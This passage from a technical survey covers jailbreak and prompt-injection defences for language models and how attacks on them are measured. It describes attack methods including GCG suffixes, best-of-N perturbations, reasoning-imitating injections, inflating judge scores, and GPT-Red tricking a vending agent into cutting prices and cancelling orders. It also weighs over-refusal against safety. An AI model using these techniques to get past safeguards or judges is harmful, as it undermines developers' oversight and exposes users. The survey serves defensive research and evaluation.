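where p(b | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with the behaviour. The maximum covers every prompt, so there is no single input to expand the loss around, and the penalty on slopes doesn't follow. If training could solve this problem, the harmful output would be very unlikely whatever anyone typed. That is what it would mean to restrict a model's outputs.

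In practice, training lowers the probability of the unwanted content only on the prompts the attacker finds. The model can do this by becoming less able to produce the content at all, or by getting better at recognising prompts that ask for it. Recognising those prompts is a classification problem, with the labels "refuse" and "comply", and the classifier can be brittle in the same way as an image classifier.

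In each of R2D2's test cases, GCG has attached a suffix to a harmful request, and the model should refuse with or without the suffix. Training the model to do so smooths its predictions over a set of suffixes, meaning that its decision becomes less sensitive to them.

The two explanations predict different results on unfamiliar attacks. If R2D2 had made the harmful content unavailable, it should have helped about as much against PAIR and TAP as against GCG. It helped less against PAIR and TAP, which suggests that much of the change is in how the model responds to certain prompts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because attacks also differ in strength, and R2D2 improved resistance to all of them.

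Strictly restricting outputs is also undesirable for some requests. A chatbot that helps people learn chemistry has to produce many of the words and facts that appear in a dangerous recipe. Its developer wants it to answer one question and refuse another that is quite similar, so a model that responded identically to all similar prompts would get one of them wrong. As with pictures, training can only aim for smoothness among prompts that should get the same answer.

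### Training a model's internal activity

Other methods try to make refusal depend less on the prompt's wording by working on the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Two from 2024 combine features of perturbation training and output restriction in different ways.

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and other researchers introduced, come closer to restricting outputs. The training data consists of harmful text and harmless text, and doesn't include any attacks. Let h₀ be the original model's internal activity at some layer and h the activity of the model in training. On harmful text, training lowers

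max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On harmless text, it lowers the distance ‖h − h₀‖ so that the model behaves as before. The trained model's activity on harmful text no longer resembles the activity that used to produce such text, and its reply tends to break down into nonsense partway through.

In principle, this works however the attacker words the prompt, because the breakdown depends on what the model is writing. But this requires the model to represent harmful and harmless text differently, and an attacker can look for prompts that blur the distinction. An adaptive attack later succeeded on every request that Nasr and colleagues tried.

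Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the input to the model's internal activity. In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues applied to jailbreaks, the attacker adds a change δ, with a limited Euclidean norm, to the internal activity h to make a harmful reply as likely as possible. Training then makes the model refuse despite the change, using losses much like R2D2's "away" and "toward" losses, along with a loss on ordinary conversations.

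This method has a budget, a starting point and a gradient search, all of which belong to perturbation research. It also has an objective about harmful output, which belongs to red teaming. If L is the loss that the attacker raises and training lowers, the same approximation as before gives

max L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ε · ‖∇ₕL‖₂.

The sum of absolute slopes becomes a Euclidean norm because the limit is now on the Euclidean size of δ, and the most damaging change of that size points along the gradient. The training therefore makes the refusal decision less sensitive to changes in the model's internal activity. In this case, making a harmful output less likely and making the model smoother are the same operation.

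The method also takes little computing power, because the internal numbers are continuous and the attacker can follow the gradient without testing whole tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues reported better resistance to jailbreaks than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computing power. The method has the same weakness as FreeLB, because some of the changes it trains on don't correspond to any prompt, and the training doesn't cover prompts that alter the internal activity by more than the budget.

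### Screening replies with a separate classifier

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and have a second model filter its replies. This is the most direct way to restrict outputs, since the system withholds a harmful reply whatever prompt produced it. Mazeika and colleagues describe filtering as the most widely used defence in products.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, from early 2025, combined a classifier that checks the prompt with one that checks the reply as the chatbot writes it. The company trained both on examples that language models generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In a test on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the chatbot alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place.

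A screen of this kind brings back part of the older problem of adversarial perturbations. The screen has a fixed set of labels, and an attacker wants it to label a harmful reply "safe". The reply must also remain useful to the attacker, so the disguise has to preserve its content, much like the word swaps and misspellings that fooled the text classifier BERT. This is harder than editing a text by hand, because the attacker has to get the chatbot to write in a way that the screen mislabels. In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote methods that attacked a safety classifier directly and beat earlier methods at getting it to accept dangerous requests.

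Recent systems also screen a model's internal activity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that monitor this activity in sensitive subject areas and can stop an answer during generation. The report also describes a separate scan that blocks unsafe replies in certain conversations, and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. These automated systems may catch a harmful request that a user has split into innocent-looking questions.

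OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many different requests, against this combination of defences.

### Over-refusal as the price of safety

Training against attacks makes an image classifier's predictions smoother, but the classifier then mislabels some ordinary pictures. Over-refusal is a similar problem in chatbots and screens, which become stricter and turn away some ordinary users.

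*Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for both sides. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people but refused too many harmless requests. The later version raised the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, and increased computing costs by about 24%. Putting these figures into Goodfellow's rule, the number of errors falls overall if attackers supply at least

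0.38 / (0.38 + 81.6) ≈ 0.5%

of requests. The threshold for Mądry and colleagues' image classifier was about 16%.

This suggests that restricting outputs can reduce performance on ordinary inputs much less than smoothing predictions does, but the two numbers come from different tests. PGD searched for the worst change to each picture, whereas the 10,000 jailbreak prompts were fixed in advance. An attacker who kept revising a prompt would succeed more than 4.4% of the time, so the gain from the defence would be smaller. The rule also treats all errors equally, although most people would accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one successful request for help with a biological weapon.

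Other defences have reduced performance on ordinary tasks far more. When Nasr and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on those tasks by almost half. Agents often read pages that contain legitimate instructions, and a filter that mistakes these for an attack can stop the whole task.

Developers have some choice about how to balance blocking harmful requests against refusing harmless ones. OpenAI says its safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity with GPT-5.6 Sol as with earlier models. It acknowledges that they also inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The company trained a later model, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse more readily when an account appears to be high-risk, so the same request can lead to an answer for one user and a refusal for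 another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### GPT-Red: training against an attacker that keeps learning

A fixed collection of attacks soon stops being useful, because a model can learn its particular patterns and remain vulnerable to new attacks. To address this, OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets together in GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues, who built it, focused on prompt injections.

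They began with tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing the web, reading email and writing code, and turned each into a contest. One round works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, one of several defender models and a place where the attacker may write, such as a single search result.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting private data sent to an outside address, and usually sees the user's latest message and the material it will alter.
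3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and revises them, then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject invalid attacks, which earn a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender carry on with the task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the goal comes about. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

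GPT-Red keeps the exercise realistic by limiting where the attacker can make changes. The attacker may change one tool response or a small set of ordinary files, but not the user's instructions or any file with special authority. Without this rule, an attacker could earn rewards by rewriting parts of the system that no outsider could reach. Some tasks also limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of the surrounding data.

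The smaller share of training devoted to jailbreaks has its own filters. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to translate or reformat it. Another rejects prompts that don't look like something a user might write.

#### Does training both sides help?

Wallace and colleagues tested the idea on a smaller scale before the main run. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model with written instructions, the same kind of model that could also try out drafts, and a model that learned during the contest. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to new attacks. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dropped when the defender learned to resist it.

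Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker retained what it had learned as it adapted to new opponents. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at breaking it but did worse on others.

An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against several different defenders reduced this problem. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which indicates that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

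The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's most robust models up to that point. It developed an attack that imitates the defending model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own earlier reasoning. Other researchers found the same weakness independently. OpenAI has chosen not to release GPT-Red (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*).

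#### How it compares with people

The comparison with human red-teamers used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. For each scenario, the researchers replaced the human-written attack with one written by a model, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attack, and much better when it could try out drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still, with a success rate of 84% compared with 13% for people, the figures OpenAI gave in its announcement.

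Some of the gap therefore comes from the chance to experiment, and some from GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. The competition's scenarios specified the goal and the place of attack, so attackers didn't have to choose them.

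GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent in a test with ten data-theft tasks, where it could choose which task to attempt next. It kept pace with GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks and solved harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress. In a separate test, after practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

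#### What the defenders learned

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red alongside its usual tasks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to every main OpenAI model since GPT-5.2. To test whether resistance to these attacks would carry over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, then used the weaker half for training and the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and all agentic coding tasks.

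GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the hardest attacks, depending on the test. So it learned to resist more than the attacks in its training data. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. None of the competition's original human attacks worked, although the automatic grader mistakenly counted one as a success.

The largest change was on attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a difficult set, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had been trained to put its developer's instructions above a user's but had not faced this kind of attacker. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red. The smaller experiment with three kinds of attacker is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers varied only the attacker.

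Most of this training doesn't fit the description of adversarial training as restricting outputs. An agent that never sent email or ran commands would resist many injections, but it would fail its tasks and lose the reward. The defender succeeds by doing what it would have done if the attacker had written nothing. If u is the user's request, s the material with the attacker's text and s₀ the same material without it, the ideal is roughly

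f(u, s) ≈ f(u, s₀).

Training an image classifier against perturbations has the same aim, but here there is no limit on how far s may be from s₀. Training on jailbreaks, by contrast, does aim at the output. Written criteria measure how close a reply comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the defender gets a higher reward the further the reply is from that answer. One training run therefore contains both effects that Mazeika and colleagues separate, and the kind of attack determines which one a developer wants.

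### Results on later models

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives figures released after the GPT-5.6 announcement. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against Sol. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time. They succeeded slightly less often against the smaller models, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. This agrees with HarmBench's finding that robustness depends more on training than on size.

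GPT-5.6 Sol improved more against injections than against jailbreaks. On an older test of injections in search results and function calls, the score rose from 0.697 for GPT-5.4 to 0.910 for Sol. On jailbreaks spread over several messages, OpenAI found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5, but it treats those results as provisional. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks with several messages. As with R2D2, the improvement was greatest on the kinds of attack covered in training.

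GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on both. OpenAI continued training against GPT-Red, and the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the share that succeeded by a factor of about 18. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

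Some of this robustness extends to unfamiliar attackers. In one set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra's refusal rates were high. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust their approach over several messages. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training. These tests ran without the separate classifiers that protect the public product, so they measure the model's own resistance.

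An outside test showed less complete protection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had collected these attacks earlier in the year, so the test doesn't show how well Astra would resist new attacks designed for it.

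## How a successful attack is defined and counted

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the testers count as a success. Gray Swan estimated an ASR of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with 15 attempts per scenario, and the figure would have been lower with only one. Robust accuracy, the usual measure for image classifiers, leaves testers much less to decide.

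To measure robust accuracy, a program checks the classifier's answers against known labels. It counts each picture once, as a failure if any change the attack tried within the budget caused an error. As long as the original label still applies to the changed input, every counted error is real, so a weak search can only overstate robustness. AdvGLUE's annotators found that the original label often no longer applied to altered sentences. Attack success rate (ASR) can be too low if the search is weak, or too high if the judge mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones.

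### How judges read a reply

The simplest method is to search each reply for common refusal phrases, such as an apology, and count the attack as successful if none appear. Zou and colleagues did this in their early tests. It needs almost no computing power, but it counts a reply that merely changes the subject as a success. Chao and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 the request and the reply and asked it to judge whether the attack had succeeded.

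OpenAI can alter or withdraw GPT-4, so Mazeika and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, to reproduce GPT-4's classifications and serve as HarmBench's judge. In each of 15 rounds, they expanded the training data with the replies that the two models had classified differently.

A 2024 study compared several judges with human labels on about 600 replies, roughly half of them harmful. It also tested the judges on three kinds of unusual reply. The table shows the percentage of replies each judge got right.

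| Judge | Human-labelled replies | Refuses, then complies | Harmless paragraph | Harmful, but not what the request asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 70 | 45 | 28 | 35 |
| Llama Guard | 67 | 51 | 99 | 73 |
| GPT-4 with Chao and colleagues' instructions | 88 | 89 | 100 | 79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 93 | 96 | 98 | 93 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the human-labelled replies, so 70% is a poor result. A trained judge isn't necessarily better than phrase matching. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe content in general, did slightly worse.

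More recent measurements are less encouraging. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, scored 596 replies from the same collection with the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models. The last column below, derived from Gao's figures, shows the ASR each judge would have produced.

| Judge | Flagged replies that people also called harmful | Harmful replies that the judge flagged | Resulting ASR |
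|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |
| Majority of human labels | – | – | 45% |

The attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 3% to 53% for the same replies. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, and larger ones would probably do better, as GPT-4 did in 2024.

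How well a judge agrees with people also depends on how it reaches its verdict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods running on the same underlying model. The two that agreed best with people split the verdict into parts. One of them, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), scores whether the model refused separately from how specific and convincing its answer is. The methods did worse on a collection that left out refusals and concentrated on ambiguous replies.

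*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies produced by five attacks on four open models, keeping only the replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of them and found 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, and 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

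Most of the flagged replies in this sample were false alarms, and an ASR counts flagged replies. But this test is much harder than HarmBench's because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so it doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary replies. It also doesn't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

### Long replies, empty replies and fooled judges

The length of a model's reply can change the measured attack success rate even when the attack and the model stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum number of tokens a model could write changed the success rate from phrase matching by up to 30%. This is probably because a longer reply has more room for a refusal phrase. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so their success rates weren't comparable even when they used the same list of phrases. HarmBench therefore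 gives every model the same token limit.

A reply can also comply without helping the attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable.

Measuring this loss is difficult with dangerous requests. Rando and colleagues point out that even human judges struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work unless they are experts. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids the problem by using questions with known answers. In one experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to refuse maths questions, used jailbreaks to make it answer them, and checked the answers. On the hardest problems, TAP and another attack cut the model's accuracy by more than 40%, and PAIR cut it by more than 80%. PAIR and TAP reduced accuracy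 even more on primary-school arithmetic, so the loss didn't clearly depend on difficulty.

HarmBench counts a faulty attempt as a success, which suits a developer who wants to fix a model's safety training. Someone who wants to know how much an attacker gains needs to subtract the lost accuracy, which would leave little gain for PAIR on hard problems.

The third distortion comes from the judge's weaknesses. A judge is a classifier, like the screens that filter a chatbot's replies, and an attacker can try to fool it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attacks using optimised text can substantially inflate the scores that model judges give. Researchers may also exploit a judge without meaning to. If an attack uses the judge's score to decide which prompts to improve, the search favours both prompts that succeed and prompts whose replies only fool the judge. In *A Coin Flip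 for Safety*, people didn't consistently find replies from later stages of an attack's search more harmful than those from earlier stages.

Mazeika and colleagues observed that PAIR and TAP used the same judge during the search and for the final score. HarmBench therefore supplies a second classifier for use during the search. The two classifiers made 51 and 41 errors on the human-labelled replies, including 26 that both made. Mazeika and colleagues consider the classifiers different enough to keep the final score valid, but an attack that exploits the search classifier's errors could still raise its final score through the errors they share.

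Judge errors can even reverse a comparison between two models. If t is the true share of attacks that succeed, the ASR that researchers should expect to measure is

(share of harmful replies flagged) × t + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − t).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two equally vulnerable systems, where half of each system's replies are harmful. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily. A similar problem occurred in an earlier study, where two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely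 made this error with other models.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Suppose each attempt at a scenario has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The same attack has an attack success rate of 1% if researchers count attempts and 63% if they count scenarios broken at least once. Robust accuracy doesn't have this ambiguity because researchers always calculate it by counting pictures.

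Published comparisons have mixed success rates based on one attempt with rates based on many. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which a new attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The GCG rate was based on one reply per request, while the new attack's rate was based on the most promising of 392 replies per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

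Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its token choices turned up. They got at least one reply judged successful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had reached 88% on the same model, with a similar number of attempts but a slightly different judge. The 83% exaggerates the danger because some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. But it shows that an attack that makes many attempts should have to do better than simply repeating the unaltered request.

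Converting a success rate per attempt into a rate per scenario requires knowing how the chance of success varies between scenarios. For example, an attack might succeed on 1% of all attempts, with 100 attempts made on each scenario. If the chance of success is 1% on every scenario, the attack succeeds at least once on about 63% of them. If it always works on one scenario in a hundred and never on the rest, it succeeds on only 1%. If it has a 10% chance on one scenario in ten and no chance on the others, it succeeds on about 10%.

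#### Best-of-N attacks

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repetition with an attack called best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request and sends N versions of it. The changes leave the request readable, so each version resembles an adversarial perturbation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when each was sent once, unchanged. With best-of-N, at least one version succeeded for 41% of the requests within 100 attempts, and for 78% within 10,000.

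Randomly changing the requests worked far better than repeating them unaltered. With 500 attempts on GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues had a success rate of 56% using random changes, about 22 times the rate from repetition alone. A prompt that had worked once produced another harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so many of these successes were partly luck, though that doesn't matter to an attacker who needs the information only once.

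Running thousands of attempts is expensive, so researchers want to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how the chance of success varies between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

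share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)ᵃ,

where a is smaller when more of the requests are very hard to break. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 16% will survive 1,000. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the ASR at 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, best-of-N's random changes did worse than another method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A benchmark that allows one attempt would therefore rank the two attacks differently from one that allows 15.

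In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that *a* is constant. In tests on small open models, *a* rose with the number of attempts, so long attacks succeeded on more requests than a fixed value would predict. Hughes and colleagues had also found that a related formula underestimated success against the models that were easiest to break. If this pattern holds for larger models, short tests will understate the risk from persistent attackers even after researchers correct for the number of attempts.

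Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 1,000 attempts at a request will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, even if the model never does anything harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand, so false alarms don't inflate their figures. However, their search sometimes stopped at a false alarm, so it may have missed a later, real success.

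Biroli's results show how uncertain the corrected figures can be. A judge called Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the replies, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who didn't know the verdicts confirmed 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. They also found harm in about 3% of a small sample of the replies that both judges had passed, though the true rate could be from 1% to 9%. Since both judges passed the great majority of replies, most of the harmful ones may have gone unflagged.

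### Comparing results across models and years

Image researchers can repeat each other's tests because the standard image datasets, their labels and the weights of many defended classifiers are public. A team that doubts a published figure can run a stronger attack on the same classifier. Schwinn and colleagues contrast this with tests of language models, which often use commercial systems as both targets and judges, so an unannounced update to either can change the attack success rate (ASR).

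A model's ASR can change with its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack prompts and the models fixed and changed only the system prompt, using instructions that gave the model a personality and didn't mention safety. One attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. In another case, the rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. Without an attack, none of the models complied with any of the harmful requests, whatever the personality. An ASR therefore describes a model under one set of instructions, and a product built on the same model with different instructions may be much easier or harder to attack.

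Schwinn and colleagues want academic researchers to work mainly on open models, share standard benchmarks and public leaderboards, and measure each kind of harm separately. For example, HarmBench's overall score includes requests for copyrighted text, but some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing it. A high attack success rate (ASR) on those requests may reflect a developer's choice instead of a failure under attack.

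Open models are better for experiments, but most people use commercial ones. Rando and colleagues accept that a real harm is worth demonstrating even when nobody can measure it precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming that serves as an existence proof, which looks for examples of failure without estimating how common they are. If a person has confirmed that a public chatbot gave usable help with a weapon, its developer has reason to act before anyone agrees on how often this happens. But a claim that one model is safer than another requires the same requests and number of attempts for both, and a separate check of the judge's errors on each.

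## What can be guaranteed about a model under attack

A measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate is a proof about every attack in a stated set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Schwinn and colleagues describe how the two fit together. Let W(x) be the worst change in a model's output that an attacker can cause by altering the input x within the rules. Computing W(x) exactly is too hard for most practical networks, but researchers can trap it between two numbers:

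worst change an attack has found ≤ W(x) ≤ worst change the certificate leaves possible.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, and a certificate proves that no allowed change can cause an error on 35 of the others. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%, because a better attack might or might not fool the classifier on the remaining 25 pictures.

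Schwinn and colleagues report that this gap is already wide for image classifiers, where most certification methods either failed to scale to large datasets or needed much more computation. They expect a wider gap for language models, which are larger and take more complicated inputs.

### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turns any image classifier into one with a certificate. The system makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label.

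Let p₁ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture with a Euclidean norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, which is about 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is

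R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof relies on overlap. If an attacker changes a picture only slightly, many of its noisy copies could equally well have come from the original. The proof then considers the least robust classifier that would still label 90% of the original's noisy copies correctly. Such a classifier makes its mistakes on the noisy pictures that are relatively more likely to come from the altered version. After a change of size d, it still gives the correct label with probability

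Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ),

where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a probability. In the example, this is 61% for a change of 0.5 and 50% at the certified radius of 0.64. For a change of 2 it is only 0.3%.

The proof works only if changes to the picture are limited in size, because a very different picture shares almost no noisy copies with the original. The classifier's answers near the original then can't be used to infer its answers near the other picture.

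A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it allows each value to change by about 3 brightness steps out of 255, and over one of 224 by 224 pixels, by less than half a step. Adversarial training can also make a classifier smoother, but it doesn't prove how smooth the classifier has become.

For text classifiers, researchers often give each word a fixed list of synonyms and let the attacker replace any number of words from their lists. A 2019 paper by Robin Jia and others, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculates a range that contains the numerical representation of every word on a list, then works out how far the classifier's output could move if each word took any value in its range. Another method replaces words with random synonyms and takes a vote among the classifier's answers, as in smoothing for images. Both proofs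 cover an enormous number of sentences, but only those that the lists allow. If a list treats "kid" and "girl" as synonyms, the proof would certify the wrong answer for some sentences.

### Erasing the suffix

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that most of these defences assume small or inconspicuous changes. A jailbreak suffix can be longer than the request it follows and look like gibberish. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe, and works as follows:

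1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Keep erasing and checking until d tokens are gone.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

If an attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request. So if the filter recognises a harmful request without the suffix, the method will also catch it with the suffix attached, whatever the suffix contains. This guarantee is a perturbation certificate, with the request as the starting input and the suffix as the limited change. For d = 20, the method runs 21 checks.

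The proof also makes the guarantee easy to measure, because the filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful requests is the lowest accuracy that erase-and-check can have under attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the task, they certified all 120 requests in their test set. Without erase-and-check, suffixes of 20 tokens could get DistilBERT to accept every harmful request.

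More checks also create more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. When defending against suffixes, the two versions still passed at least 97% and 98% of safe prompts. The proof doesn't rule out an attacker making a safe prompt look harmful, but users have little reason to do that to their own prompts.

The number of checks grows quickly when the attacker has more freedom. If up to 20 of an input's 30 tokens may be the attacker's, the method needs 21 checks when those tokens must come at the end, 411 when they form one block anywhere in the input, and about a billion when they can be scattered. Even with the fast DistilBERT filter, protecting against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for two. Kumar and colleagues found that checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of the suffix attacks they tried, but this version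 has no certificate.

A certificate that covers longer suffixes isn't always better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, observe that a few added words can make a harmful request harmless, for example by telling the model not to answer it. A filter certified to ignore every suffix would still flag this harmless prompt. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request, as PAIR and TAP do, unless the filter recognises the new wording.

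### SmoothLLM and its assumptions

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends the chatbot itself with random changes to the prompt. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each. The chatbot replies to every copy, and a judge decides which replies are harmful. If more than half are harmful, it returns one of those replies. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

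The method relies on optimised suffixes being fragile. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the token-search attack, succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and about half against Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut these rates to below 1%. A harmful request in ordinary language usually remains readable after such changes, so the chatbot can recognise it and refuse.

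Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee by assuming that a suffix stops working completely once at least k of its characters change. They call such a suffix k-unstable. If p is the probability that a randomly changed copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that SmoothLLM gives a safe reply is

Σ C(N, t) · pᵗ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and p = 0.8, the chance is 99.4%. The calculation also takes for granted that the judge is always right.

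The assumption about suffixes turns out to be false. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed different numbers of characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success rates fell steadily as the number of changes grew but never suddenly dropped to zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with characters changed at random positions, they fitted the curve

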